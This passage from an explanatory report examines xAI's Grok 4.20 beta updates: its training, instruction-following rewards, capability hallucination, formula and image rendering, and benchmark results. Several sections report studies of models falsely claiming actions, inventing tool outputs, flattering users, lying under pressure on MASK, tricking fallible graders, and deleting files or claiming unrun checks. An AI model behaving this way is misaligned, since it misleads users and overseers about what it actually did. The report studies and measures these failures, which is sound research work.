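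xAI has a milder warning in its own results. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company reported a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question. Grok 4 had gone along with the user at a rate of 0.07. For Grok 4.1, the model that users preferred in nearly two comparisons out of three, the rate was 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without. The card doesn't establish why. xAI had trained the model for a more likeable personality, but it had also trained it against sycophancy. For Grok 4.20, the rate fell to 0.04 in single-agent mode, so whatever feedback xAI used in the new model's training did not produce GPT-4o's problem on this test.

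### What xAI has said about training Grok

xAI's most direct account of how it made Grok 4.20 takes up three sentences of the system card. The company first trained the model on public data, data from third parties and data it had generated itself. A middle stage improved particular kinds of knowledge and ability. Post-training then combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". Human signals could be ratings from users of the app, or they could be judgments by paid annotators. Synthetic signals presumably come from other models that grade the answers.

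The card is more specific about safety training. xAI taught the model when to refuse requests through supervised fine-tuning on examples that reason about its refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests. The training data combined synthetic material with "production data", which means data from real use of the live service. The card doesn't specify how old that data was, whether any of it came from the beta, or whether training continued after 17 February. During reinforcement learning, another model judged the severity of undesirable behaviour, and xAI lowered the reward accordingly. The card doesn't describe a weekly cycle anywhere, or an ability to learn that earlier models lacked.

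The training methods and data that xAI lists for Grok 4.20 closely resemble those it lists for Grok 4.1. The Grok 4.1 model card lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on human feedback, on answers that a program can check, and on grades from other models. It also includes "data from users or contractors" among the sources for the main training run, which the Grok 4.20 card omits from its corresponding list. The Grok 4.20 card would be a natural place to disclose a new way of learning from users, but it doesn't describe one. However, both cards are short safety documents, and xAI may have left out a method it regards as a trade secret.

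xAI rarely gives details about user data in any case. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a Stanford University research centre's assessment of AI companies, gave xAI a score of zero for disclosing the main sources of usage data in its training. Silence about learning from users is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

The two-week rollout of Grok 4.1 is the closest documented precedent for weekly updates. xAI compared answers on live traffic and measured factual errors on a sample of real requests for information. Using models as graders would have saved time, since xAI could score new training answers without waiting for annotators. But xAI didn't say in the announcement that it trained each preliminary build on the responses to the previous one. It could have prepared several candidate builds in advance.

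xAI had claimed to learn quickly from users before. In its July 2025 statement about Grok's antisemitic posts, the company said that its millions of users on X made it possible to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". In that description, users reveal a fault and xAI's staff then retrain the model. Musk's sentence about Grok 4.20 could refer to a faster version of the same process.

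SpaceXAI gave a fuller account of how it trained Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026. For the supplemental training, it used engineering data and selected model-written material on reasoning and technical subjects. For supervised fine-tuning, it used examples that Grok 4.5 had rewritten, on subjects from science to office work, and used models to filter out the faulty ones. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, web development and computer-aided design.

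In this account, one Grok model helped to train the next, which is perhaps the closest thing to "recursive intelligence growth" in the company's documents. People designed and ran the training pipeline, and the announcement doesn't mention learning from live users. Grok 4.6 is a larger and different kind of update from Beta 2, so we can't infer from its training how xAI made Beta 2. But even after buying Cursor, the company still described its main models as the product of separate training stages.

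### Which reading fits Grok 4.20

The evidence moderately favours retraining in batches, with changes to the system prompt and the app in between. xAI had the data and the training system, and had recently tested preliminary checkpoints on users. The two version dates in its API names, five days apart, also fit a series of separate checkpoints. If this reading is right, Musk's statement that the model "learns rapidly" plausibly means that xAI can retrain and replace it quickly. It is less certain whether the retraining used feedback from the beta. Using it would have been an obvious step, and Musk had asked for criticism, but xAI has not confirmed it.

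The main reason to suspect prompt and software changes is that they are easy to make. Companies make them all the time, and it would be surprising if xAI made none during the seven-week beta. They could explain much of what users noticed in Beta 2, particularly its two items about images. They are unlikely to explain everything xAI did in those weeks, unless the API names with newer dates referred to the same old weights.

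Almost continuous updating has the least support. Cursor's example shows that it is feasible, but no xAI document describes it for Grok 4.20, and the press accounts that do can be traced to the company only through Musk's one sentence. The system card also reports results for a "final deployed checkpoint", which fits a series of versions that ended. xAI could have updated the model every few hours during the beta and frozen it before those tests, but it has not published a description of such a process or any measurement of what the model gained from it.

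## Beta 2: following instructions and describing its own abilities correctly

The Grok account announced Beta 2 on X at 06:09 UTC on 3 March 2026, two weeks into the beta. According to Basenor, the announcement named five areas of improvement, starting with instruction following and capability hallucination. xAI gave no figures for any of them and didn't describe how it made the changes.

A company can measure some of this before a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which came out two days after Beta 2, describes one way to do it. OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. It then used automatic labels to estimate how often the new model would misrepresent its actions. xAI also had recent conversations, and users would have learned more from a before-and-after figure than from a list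 of topics, though OpenAI's check was for a full model release and would be a lot to ask of a beta update.

### Four kinds of constraint

A request usually combines a task, such as summarising a report, with constraints on how to do it. Constraints can set the format (a table or three bullet points), the length (at most 100 words) or the scope (what the answer must cover or leave out). A persistence constraint also applies to later replies, as when a user asks for British spelling "from now on".

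A model can easily stop following an instruction meant to last the whole conversation, because it keeps no separate list of rules in force. The instruction stays where the user wrote it, which after twenty exchanges may be thousands of tokens before the latest question. One lapse also makes the next more likely. If the user asked for British spelling, for example, and the model uses American spelling once, that spelling becomes part of the text it continues.

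Instructions can also conflict. If xAI's system prompt requires brief answers and the user wants a long essay, the model needs an order of priority. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training models to follow the system message over the developer's instructions, and the developer's over the user's. The faster of the two main GPT-5 models still did worse than its predecessor on some tests of this ordering.

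Sometimes the constraint conflicts with the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. Many models write a usable recipe but break the rule. Models trained heavily on constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

### Training on constraints that a program can check

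A few lines of code can count words or bullet points, so a company can train a model on such constraints without paying people to grade the answers. Pyatkin and colleagues took ordinary requests from a public dataset and attached up to six constraints to each, leaving out combinations that contradicted each other. The model wrote 16 answers to every request. A small program checked each constraint, and the reward for an answer was a weighted sum of the results:

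R = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In the simplest case, v is 1 if the answer meets a constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and w is that constraint's weight. Reinforcement learning then made the better answers in each group of 16 more likely.

This works partly because models can often already produce a compliant answer, but not reliably. *VerIF* (2025) reports a test of two models on IFEval, an older benchmark with 25 kinds of checkable constraint. The success rate was over 20% higher with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one. Training can make models succeed more consistently on some of the prompts they now get right only occasionally.

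Training that included IFEval's constraints raised one eight-billion-parameter model's score on that test from 81.1% to 92.2%. The training took about a day on eight processors. Pyatkin and colleagues also built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 kinds of constraint that the model had not trained on. The model's score on IFBench rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, so some of what it learned carried over to new constraints, but it still failed more than half the time.

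This training also made answers less useful. Asked to solve a problem about a flower shop's profits while using certain keywords, one trained model printed the keywords over and over and never solved the problem. On a test of general chat quality, the eight-billion-weight model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a bonus for answers that a separate reward model also rated highly, and a penalty for those it didn't. Chat quality recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%. If xAI trained Beta 2 this way, it faced the same choice between strict compliance and useful answers. Separately, a more obedient model might also obey harmful requests.

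### One prompt, two scores

Suppose a student writes: "Explain what causes tides in three bullet points, using at most 40 words. Leave out the Sun. End this and every later reply with the word Done." The model answers in three bullet points, doesn't mention the Sun, and ends with "Done", but uses 46 words.

The reply met three of the pupil's four constraints, so it scores 75% when counted per constraint. It scores zero when counted per prompt, because that method requires meeting all four. The per-constraint count is more useful for training because a per-prompt reward would score this reply the same as one that ignored all the pupil's instructions, and the model would learn nothing from the difference.

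The choice of count affects how large a company's reported progress looks. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, and failures are independent, it will satisfy all four in about 66% of prompts (0.9⁴). At 95% per constraint, that becomes 81%. The same improvement is five percentage points when counted by constraint and about 16 when counted by prompt. Real failures aren't independent, since some prompts are hard for every model, but the gap between the counts remains large. On prompts with up to five constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, got everything right 21% of the time and made at most one mistake 44% of the time.

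IFBench prompts have only one or two constraints, so the counts differ less there. The benchmark has a strict score, based on the reply as written, and a loose score, which also counts replies that pass after a program removes the first or last line and some formatting. If the pupil's reply broke the 40-word limit only because it opened with "Sure, here is a short explanation", it would fail the strict check but could pass the loose one. The API version of Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% on IFBench, according to LLMBase's *xAI Models*, but one version's score can't show what Beta 2 changed.

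IFBench also doesn't test whether "Done" still appears twenty replies later. In its longest conversations, the user makes a request, the model replies, and the user asks it to rewrite that reply under a constraint. But Basenor presented drift in longer prompts as the main complaint that Beta 2's first item addressed. To test whether Beta 2 reduced this drift, someone would have to give both it and the first beta a rule in the first message, then check many replies later whether each still follows it.

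### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Beta 2's second item, capability hallucination, covers both claiming abilities the chatbot lacks and denying abilities it has. For example, a chatbot may write "I've added the meeting to your calendar" when it has no calendar tool, and the user may then miss the meeting. It may also write "I can't look for pictures" when its image search works, and the user may never try the feature again.

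Basenor's first article on Beta 2 mentioned only false claims of ability. A later one also included cases in which the model wrongly said it couldn't do something. Researchers also group these errors differently. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts false claims about limits along with false claims of ability, and includes promises a chatbot can't be expected to keep, such as confidentiality. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate business software, has separate labels for misjudging what a tool can do, claiming an action that doesn't appear in the log, and claiming to have finished a task when the evidence shows otherwise. xAI could have reduced one of these errors without reducing the others.

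Real conversations also contain milder forms. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines how chatbots in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, answered requests beyond their abilities. Some refused, some answered with qualifications, and some steered the user to a different task. Others pretended to comply, or attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. A user who gets one of the last two replies has little chance of learning what the chatbot can't do.

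### Why this is different from getting facts wrong

LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* described the second item as a reduction in "plausible but incorrect information". That description fits factual hallucination, which is a different fault.

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and Grok replies, "I checked the tower's website. It opened in 1889." The date is correct, but if Grok never visited the website, the reply contains a capability hallucination. If Grok did visit the website but wrote 1899, it described its actions correctly and made a factual error. A tester can find the wrong date using a reference book, but needs a record of tool calls to find the invented visit.

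OpenAI reports factual errors and false claims about actions in separate sections of the GPT-5 card, with different tests for each. By contrast, Basenor put Beta 2's item under a heading about hallucinations falling by two-thirds, from about 12% to 4.2%, and credited that fall to Grok's agents checking each other's work. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure what Beta 2 was meant to fix. The same is true of the "extremely low hallucination rates" in the Google Cloud description of xAI's model, where the term isn't defined.

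### Why models misdescribe themselves

A language model describes its abilities the same way it describes anything else, by writing a likely continuation of the text before it. Its training text includes many other assistants, such as older chatbots that couldn't browse the web and human staff who could pass on a complaint or call a colleague. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026), a study of chatbots that claim to be helping someone in danger, suggests that models also infer abilities from their role. A real assistant at a water park could call security, so a model playing that role writes as if it could too.

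A model's statement about its own abilities can also be true in one product and false in another. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, but many API requests don't use it. Grok can correctly say "I can make you a picture" in the app, which has Grok Imagine, but not in an API request with no tools, even though the weights may be identical.

A model can also make the opposite error and deny having a feature that was added after its training. Custom agents, for example, began to reach Grok's users on 4 March. If xAI had finished a checkpoint in February, its training data would probably have contained no examples of them, and the model might deny that they existed unless the system prompt mentioned them.

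Finally, a model can claim to have done something it hasn't, such as writing "I've sent the email" without calling an email tool. Training may encourage this, because a grader who sees only the reply may score a confident report of success higher than an honest admission of failure. OpenAI warns that models can learn to trick fallible graders in this way.

### How often models make such claims

Lee tested eight models, including xAI's later Grok 4.5, in 13,600 sessions. Each model played an assistant at a place such as a bar, park or library, with no tools and no explanation of its limits, and then read about a dispute or an injury. A reply such as "I'll call the police" counted as a false claim, but telling the user to call the staff did not.

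When one person described a fight in a bar, Grok 4.5 made no false claims in 100 sessions. When the people involved argued with each other in the conversation, it made them in 98. For a quarrel over a restaurant table, the number rose similarly, from 4 to 97. But it made no such claims in scenarios about violence between partners, perhaps because safety training had taught it how to respond. Lee used only one wording for each scenario, and the versions with several speakers also included instructions on how to structure replies. The results show how easily the behaviour can appear, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it.

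In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when a tool they need is missing. They chose 296 tools, wrote requests that could not be answered without the right one, and withheld it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, invented a tool or its output 34.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning that taught it to reason before using tools, the rate rose to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%.

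Meanwhile, the model's IFEval score fell only slightly, from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. So if Beta 2 follows instructions better, that isn't evidence that it describes its own abilities more accurately. xAI has used reinforcement learning to teach tool use since Grok 4, so the risk Yin and colleagues describe is relevant to Grok. But the size of that risk depends heavily on the model. Qwen3-32B, which is newer and larger, invented tools in 5.1% of cases with reasoning off and 8.8% with it on.

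A model can also have the right tool and misreport what happened when it used it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that returned nothing usable, such as an account balance reading "#Zx!!". The model gave a false account in 14.1% of the 688 cases where the tool should have been able to supply the answer, nearly always by presenting a value it didn't have. False claims of inability, such as "I am not able to access account balances", made up about 0.15% of replies. The model gave a false account 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, and never when the tool reported an error.

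In another 336 cases studied by Sethi and colleagues, the tool didn't offer what the user wanted, so a refusal on those grounds was honest. An automatic judge that hadn't been given the tool's description marked such refusals as false. Anyone testing Grok's app would have a similar problem, because outsiders have only an unofficial copy of its system prompt and can't always tell whether Grok is mistaken when it says it can't do something.

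### What xAI could have changed in two weeks

The quickest remedy is an accurate list of tools in the system prompt, preferably generated from the same settings that turn the tools on. The app and the API then each get their own list, which includes new features the day they launch.

How well an instruction works depends on the model and the wording. Yin and colleagues told their heavily trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given, and the rate of invention fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Sethi and colleagues cut false accounts from 14.1% to 0.87% with an instruction to begin each answer by stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". The models may explain part of the difference, but the wording clearly mattered, because the rate fell only to 6.5% when Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to check the tool's result without giving the model a way to declare failure.

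Software can catch some of the remaining errors. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking, before a call runs, that the tool exists and accepts the model's inputs. After the call, the app can compare the answer with the log and send it back for correction if, for example, the model writes "I searched the web" but the log contains no search. *ToolHACE* (2026) offers finer labels for this comparison, including ones for answers that contradict the tool's output or omit part of it. In Grok's multi-agent mode, the log would have to include the sub-agents' calls, because the leader may truthfully report a search that another agent made. A promise such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" can't be checked against a log of past calls, so the app would also need to check promises against the list of tools.

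Developers can train a model to admit when it can't complete a task. For GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools, removed images that users were asking about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do what was asked. When its browsing tools were broken, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier o3 model. When images were missing, the rates were 9% and 87%. The models differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gap. Developers can also filter the examples a model learns from. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded any that called a tool outside the list or used values the conversation hadn't supplied.

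A company that trains only against false claims of ability could easily overcorrect and end up with a chatbot that denies abilities it has. Yin and colleagues trained their model to prefer admitting when a tool was missing and using the tool when it was available. Inventions fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks also dropped, from 0.45 to 0.34.

The two weeks before Beta 2 were ample time to write new prompt text and check logs. A short round of training was also possible but would have been harder to fit in, since Grok 4.20 is presumably far larger than the models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained in a day.

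Basenor suggested that Grok's four agents help by catching each other's overconfident claims. But the agents were already in the first beta, so their presence alone can't explain an improvement in Beta 2, and agents that run on the same weights may share a mistaken belief about their tools. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says the company trained that later model to understand the software around it in a product called Grok Bot, but xAI has not said whether it changed the prompt, the software or the weights for Beta 2.

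## Beta 2: displaying mathematics and finding images

Beta 2's other three items concern formulas, image searches and answers with several images. Errors in any of these can come from the text the model writes, from the app that turns that text into a page, or from the model using a notation the app doesn't support.

### One formula on its way to the screen

Suppose a student asks Grok how to calculate average velocity, and the model's answer includes this text:

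`\(v = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{t_2 - t_1}\)`

In LaTeX, `\frac` builds a fraction from the two groups in braces that follow it, and an underscore turns the next character into a subscript. The delimiters `\(` and `\)` show the app where the formula begins and ends. A formula on its own line goes between `\[` and `\]` or between double dollar signs instead.

A chat app typically passes the answer through two programs. First, a Markdown parser converts headings, lists and bold type into HTML. Then a mathematics renderer searches the page for delimiters and replaces the text between them with a typeset formula. MathJax and KaTeX are widely used renderers, though Grok's app may use another.

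The parser changes the text before the renderer reads it. MathJax's *TeX and LaTeX in HTML documents* warns of conflicts with Markdown, which uses underscores for italics. The velocity formula contains four underscores. If a parser treats them as italic marks, it removes them, and the text that reaches the renderer no longer shows which numbers are subscripts.

### Where formulas break

The simplest fault is a delimiter that the app doesn't recognise. People who write LaTeX often put short formulas between single dollar signs, and a model trained on scientific papers will tend to do the same. But the default list in KaTeX's *Auto-render Extension* doesn't include them, so the student would see the raw notation. xAI could fix this by training the model to use other delimiters, naming the right ones in the system prompt, or adding the single dollar sign to the app's list. The last option is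 the most reliable because it works whichever delimiter the model writes.

That fix can garble sentences that contain prices. Take the sentence "Tickets cost `$5` for children and `$9` for adults." A renderer that accepts single dollar signs may treat everything between them as a formula, removing both signs and running the words together in italics. For this reason, MathJax doesn't treat single dollar signs as math delimiters by default. xAI could do the same and have the model write `\(` instead, or it could train the model to put a backslash before the dollar sign in a price. Either way, the model and the app have to follow the same convention.

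Backslashes can also disappear. Pandoc's *Backslash escapes* explains that in Markdown, a backslash before a punctuation mark makes the mark appear as ordinary text. The parser drops the backslash, so `\(` becomes a plain bracket. `\frac` survives because its backslash comes before a letter. The renderer then finds no delimiters, and the student sees `(v = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{t_2 - t_1})`. The model wrote correct LaTeX, so retraining it is the wrong remedy. The app should set formulas aside before the parser runs and put them back afterwards. Until xAI fixes this, a line in the prompt could have the model use double dollar signs, which contain no backslashes.

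A lost backslash can produce a formula that looks fine but is wrong. In a forum post titled *Jekyll eats backslashes in `\{` and `\}`*, someone preparing class notes found that the website builder Jekyll was removing the backslashes before braces. LaTeX uses plain braces only for grouping and doesn't display them, so KaTeX showed mathematical sets without their braces. A reader is less likely to report this error than a screen full of backslashes.

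The same fault in a system prompt could make the model format mathematics incorrectly. elifuzz's *grok* (2026), an unofficial collection of xAI's prompts, includes one for the coding model Grok Code Fast 1. In this copy, the model is supposed to put plain round or square brackets around formulas. xAI almost certainly wrote the brackets with backslashes, which were lost in copying. If the model had received the damaged version, it would have written formulas that a renderer couldn't find.

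Another fault appears only while the model is writing. Chat apps show an answer as it arrives, so a formula may briefly end at `\frac{s_2 - s`. If the app waits for the closing delimiter, the reader sees raw notation that suddenly turns into a fraction. If it sends the unfinished formula to the renderer, it gets an error, although according to KaTeX's *Options*, the renderer can instead show invalid LaTeX as source text, in red by default. The app has to hold the formula back until it is complete. Retraining the model or changing the prompt would not help, because even a perfect formula arrives in pieces. Basenor listed equations "broken mid-formula" among the problems Beta 2 addressed, which fits this fault, but the description is the blog's own.

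Retraining is the best fix when the model writes bad LaTeX, for example by leaving out a brace. xAI could run the formulas in training answers through a renderer and lower the reward for each error. This would catch a missing brace but not a wrong equation.

The unofficial prompts contain one small clue about Beta 2. A December 2025 prompt in elifuzz's collection, apparently Grok 4.1's, requires "proper LaTeX syntax". The copy of Grok 4.20's prompt from 17 February, the day the beta opened, has no such line. xAI could have restored it in minutes, and that might have produced the improvement it announced. But Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 4.3 Beta System Prompt* (2026), a copy dated 27 April, doesn't have the line either. That copy is mostly tool descriptions and may be incomplete, so it can't show whether xAI used this fix.

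### How the model comes to search for images

The app gives the model a written description of its image-search tool. After reading the user's message, the model starts either an ordinary answer or a tool call, depending on the message, the description and its training. A search is very likely after "Show me photos of Mount Fuji" and unlikely after a request to prove a theorem. With "Tell me about axolotls", the wording of the tool's description could determine whether the model searches.

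The image search description in elifuzz's copy of the Grok 4.20 prompt is confusing. It recommends a search when Grok discusses the news or describes a person or object. It then restricts searches to cases where "the following factors are met", and the first factor is whether the user explicitly asked for images. This rules out a search for the axolotl question only if Grok reads it strictly. A checkpoint that follows instructions more literally might therefore search less often, even if xAI hadn't changed the tool.

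The apparent Grok 4.1 prompt contains the same description, so xAI seems to have carried it over to the new model unchanged. By late April, according to the copy from Leaked System Prompts, xAI had replaced it with a shorter one that omitted the list of factors. The model was now to search whenever a request involved something visual and images would add value. xAI may have made this edit for Beta 2, or later for Grok 4.3, when it also changed what the tool does with the images it finds.

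xAI had cured unwanted searches with a prompt edit before. In July 2025, Grok 4 responded to the question "What is your surname?" by searching the web, where it found a meme about itself and repeated the name "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. As Willison (2025) reported, xAI changed the system prompt to reduce both problems.

A prompt edit that only discourages searching will usually prevent some useful searches as well as unnecessary ones. To reduce both missed and unnecessary searches, xAI would need a clearer description or a model better at judging when a message needs images. It could train such a model with reinforcement learning on messages that people had labelled as needing images or not.

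### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a trigger works. Precision is the share of searches that the user's message called for. Recall is the share of messages needing images for which the trigger started a search. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume 1,000 messages, of which 100 need images.

| | Old trigger | New trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 150 | 100 |
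| Needed searches | 80 | 80 |
| Unnecessary searches | 70 | 20 |
| Missed searches | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 80/150 = 53% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Recall | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |

The new trigger avoids 50 unnecessary searches without missing any more of the needed ones. Overall accuracy would make the improvement look much smaller, from 91% to 96%. Even a trigger that never fired would score 90%, because most messages don't need images.

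Precision can also rise while the product gets worse. If a cautious trigger fired only 40 times and was right 38 times, its precision would be 95%, but 62 of the 100 people who needed images would get none.

Basenor headed this Beta 2 item "Image Search Trigger Precision", and LatestLY wrote of "more precise triggering", so the word "precision" probably comes from xAI's announcement. Basenor said it meant fewer unnecessary searches and fewer missed ones. If that is right, recall improved too, and xAI used "precision" loosely to mean that Grok searches at the right times.

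Precision is easier for xAI to measure than recall, since its staff can sample logged searches and judge whether each was needed. To estimate recall, they also have to look through messages that didn't trigger a search and find the ones that should have. With the old trigger in the example, they would read about 43 such messages for every miss they found. They would also have to agree on which messages need images, and reasonable people might disagree about cases like the axolotl.

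Developers can now run a similar test through the API. According to xAI's *Web Search* documentation, the company's software development kit records each successful image search. A developer can compare a set of labelled messages with that record to calculate both measures. But xAI added image search to the API only on 27 May, so this test can't compare Beta 2 with the first beta.

### Several images in one answer

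A search gives the model a list of images, three by default and at most ten, according to elifuzz's copy of the Grok 4.20 prompt. To show one, the model writes a render component with the image's ID, and the app replaces it with the picture. The app arranges pictures from consecutive components in a carousel, a row that the user can swipe through. The prompt bars the model from placing images in tables or lists, or at the end of an answer.

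The API uses a more common notation, which xAI documents as a Markdown image embed. It consists of an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets and the image's web address in round brackets. The model processes the images themselves before it writes, so it can leave out a bad match. In an example answer in the documentation, the address of a rocket picture on *Astronomy* magazine's website is 92 characters long, and one wrong character could break it. A short ID is easier to copy correctly, but the app has to record which picture it stands for.

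A correct reference can also fail if the website hosting the picture has deleted it, responds slowly, or blocks other sites from displaying it. The more pictures an answer has, the more likely at least one will be missing. If each picture loads 97% of the time, independently of the others, all the pictures appear in 91% of answers with three pictures but only 74% of answers with ten. Raising the rate for each picture to 99.5% would increase the ten-picture figure to 95%.

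A missing picture can disrupt the rest of the answer. If the app waits for every image before showing the carousel, one slow website delays them all. If the app removes the empty space, a picture the text describes as "the third" may now be the second. And if the model leaves out the mark that ends a render component, the app may treat the next paragraph as part of the component and hide it. xAI's example has a milder mismatch, since its text mentions "several high-quality images" but it contains only one. xAI may have shortened the example, but a user who got that answer would reasonably think the other pictures had failed to load.

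The app is the best place to handle a missing file. It can show the remaining pictures and mark the gap, and it can download pictures before the model writes the answer. The image-search tool in the Grok 4.3 prompt saves its results to disk, so that later version could have detected a dead link in time for the model to choose another picture. Training or clearer instructions would help more with a wrong ID or a missing end mark.

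Basenor and LatestLY both took the Beta 2 item to include pictures that Grok generates. A refusal or delay at Grok Imagine can spoil a set of generated pictures even if every web link works.

### Repairs that need no new weights

xAI could have made all three improvements without changing Grok 4.20's weights. The item about several images points most clearly to the app, because even a perfect model can't stop an outside website from deleting a photograph. The search trigger fits a prompt edit, the remedy xAI had used the previous July. The LaTeX item is harder to place, since the same broken formula can come from the model, the parser or the renderer. A round of post-training could also have helped with all three, and xAI may have combined several methods.

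A user could have gathered better evidence at the time by asking an older Grok model in the same app for formulas and pictures before and after 3 March. A repair to the shared display software would probably have improved the older model's answers too, while new weights for Grok 4.20 would not have. xAI announced the changes as improvements to Grok 4.20, which is slight evidence that the change was specific to that model or its instructions, but companies often list app repairs under a model's name.

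## What tests show about Grok 4.20 and its updates

Most published scores for Grok 4.20 are for the version dated 0309, which reached developers a week after Beta 2. They compare it with older Grok models and with competitors, and only a few give any indication of how Grok 4.20 changed during the beta.

### Scores for the 0309 version

In early 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models independently of their makers, combined ten tests into its Intelligence Index. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* describes one of them, and the others cover areas such as science questions, coding, long documents and customer support. Grok 4.20 scored 48 on the index, the technology news site The Decoder reported in March. Grok 4 had scored 42, and the leading models of the time scored 57.

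Grok 4.20 did much better than Grok 4 at following instructions. Elizabeta Kuzevska, co-founder of Revenue Experts AI, quoted a post in which Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on IFBench with 82.9%. That was 29.2 points above Grok 4's score.

These scores are for the version that reasons before it answers. Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) gives Artificial Analysis' results for the version that doesn't, which scored 29.7 on the index and 47.8% on IFBench. Its IFBench score was 35 points lower than the reasoning version's, a bigger gap than Grok 4.20's gain over Grok 4. Anyone comparing two betas has to use the same mode for both, because the difference between modes could easily hide the effect of an update.

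### What the 78% rate measures

Grok 4.20 also set a record in March with a "non-hallucination rate" of 78% on AA-Omniscience. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer correctly, partly correctly or incorrectly, or it can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate as:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

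The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. On those questions, Grok 4.20 gave a wrong answer 22% of the time. It declined or was partly right the other 78% of the time, which is its non-hallucination rate.

A model can improve this rate by declining more often, even if it gives no more correct answers. Suppose one model faces 1,000 questions, answers 300 correctly and 140 incorrectly, and declines the other 560. Its hallucination rate is 140/700, or 20%. A second model answers 500 correctly and 300 incorrectly and declines 200, for a rate of 300/500, or 60%. The second model gives more correct answers, but it is also more likely to mislead someone who can't check them.

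Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which adds points for correct answers, deducts points for wrong ones and does neither for refusals. If we subtract the percentage wrong from the percentage right, the cautious model scores 16 and the bolder one 20. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in the spring of 2026, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, and no version of Grok was in the top three.

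xAI's models have moved in both directions on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest share of correct answers, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Grok 4.20 then took the record for the lowest rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026), the next model gained eight points in accuracy but lost eight points on the non-hallucination rate.

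These records did not last. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those from March. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, probably mainly because it declines questions it can't answer.

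Artificial Analysis marks Grok 4.20 as deprecated and recommends Grok 4.3. Grok has also fallen behind in everyday chat on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. No Grok model was in its top 15 on 22 November (Arena, 2026). xAI's newer models do better on Arena's Alignment Index, which measures failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that never took place. In October, Arena named Grok 4.7 among the index's highest-scoring models.

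### The fall from 12% to 4.2% came with Grok 4.1

In its November 2025 announcement of Grok 4.1, xAI reported that hallucinations had dropped from about 12% to 4.2% and attributed the improvement to post-training. Much of the coverage of Grok 4.20, including Basenor's account of Beta 2, credits this drop to the model's four agents, but they can't have caused it because the Grok 4.20 beta opened three months after xAI reported it.

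The 4.2% rate and the 22% that Artificial Analysis later measured don't show that Grok got worse, because the two tests used different questions and calculations. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, gets 50 wrong and declines 150, it has given wrong answers to 5% of the questions. By Artificial Analysis' formula, its hallucination rate is 25%, because the 50 wrong answers are a quarter of the 200 questions it didn't get right.

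Grok 4.20's agents might catch each other's factual errors, but xAI has published no test that compares the model's factual hallucinations with and without them. The closest evidence in its system card concerns overconfidence, on which the multi-agent mode did worse.

### xAI's own comparisons with Grok 4

The system card gives results for Grok 4.20 next to those for Grok 4. Lower is better on all four measures below.

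| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20, single-agent | Grok 4.20, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty under pressure (MASK) | 0.43 | 0.27 | not reported |
| Calibration error (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Changing an answer to suit the user | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Changing a response to suit the user's opinion | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

MASK tests whether a model will state something it doesn't believe. xAI put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to lie, then asked about the same matter in a separate, neutral setting to find out what it believed, and compared the two responses. xAI counted a response as a lie only if the model's beliefs were consistent and the response explicitly contradicted them. A model can therefore lower its score by being evasive as well as by telling the truth.

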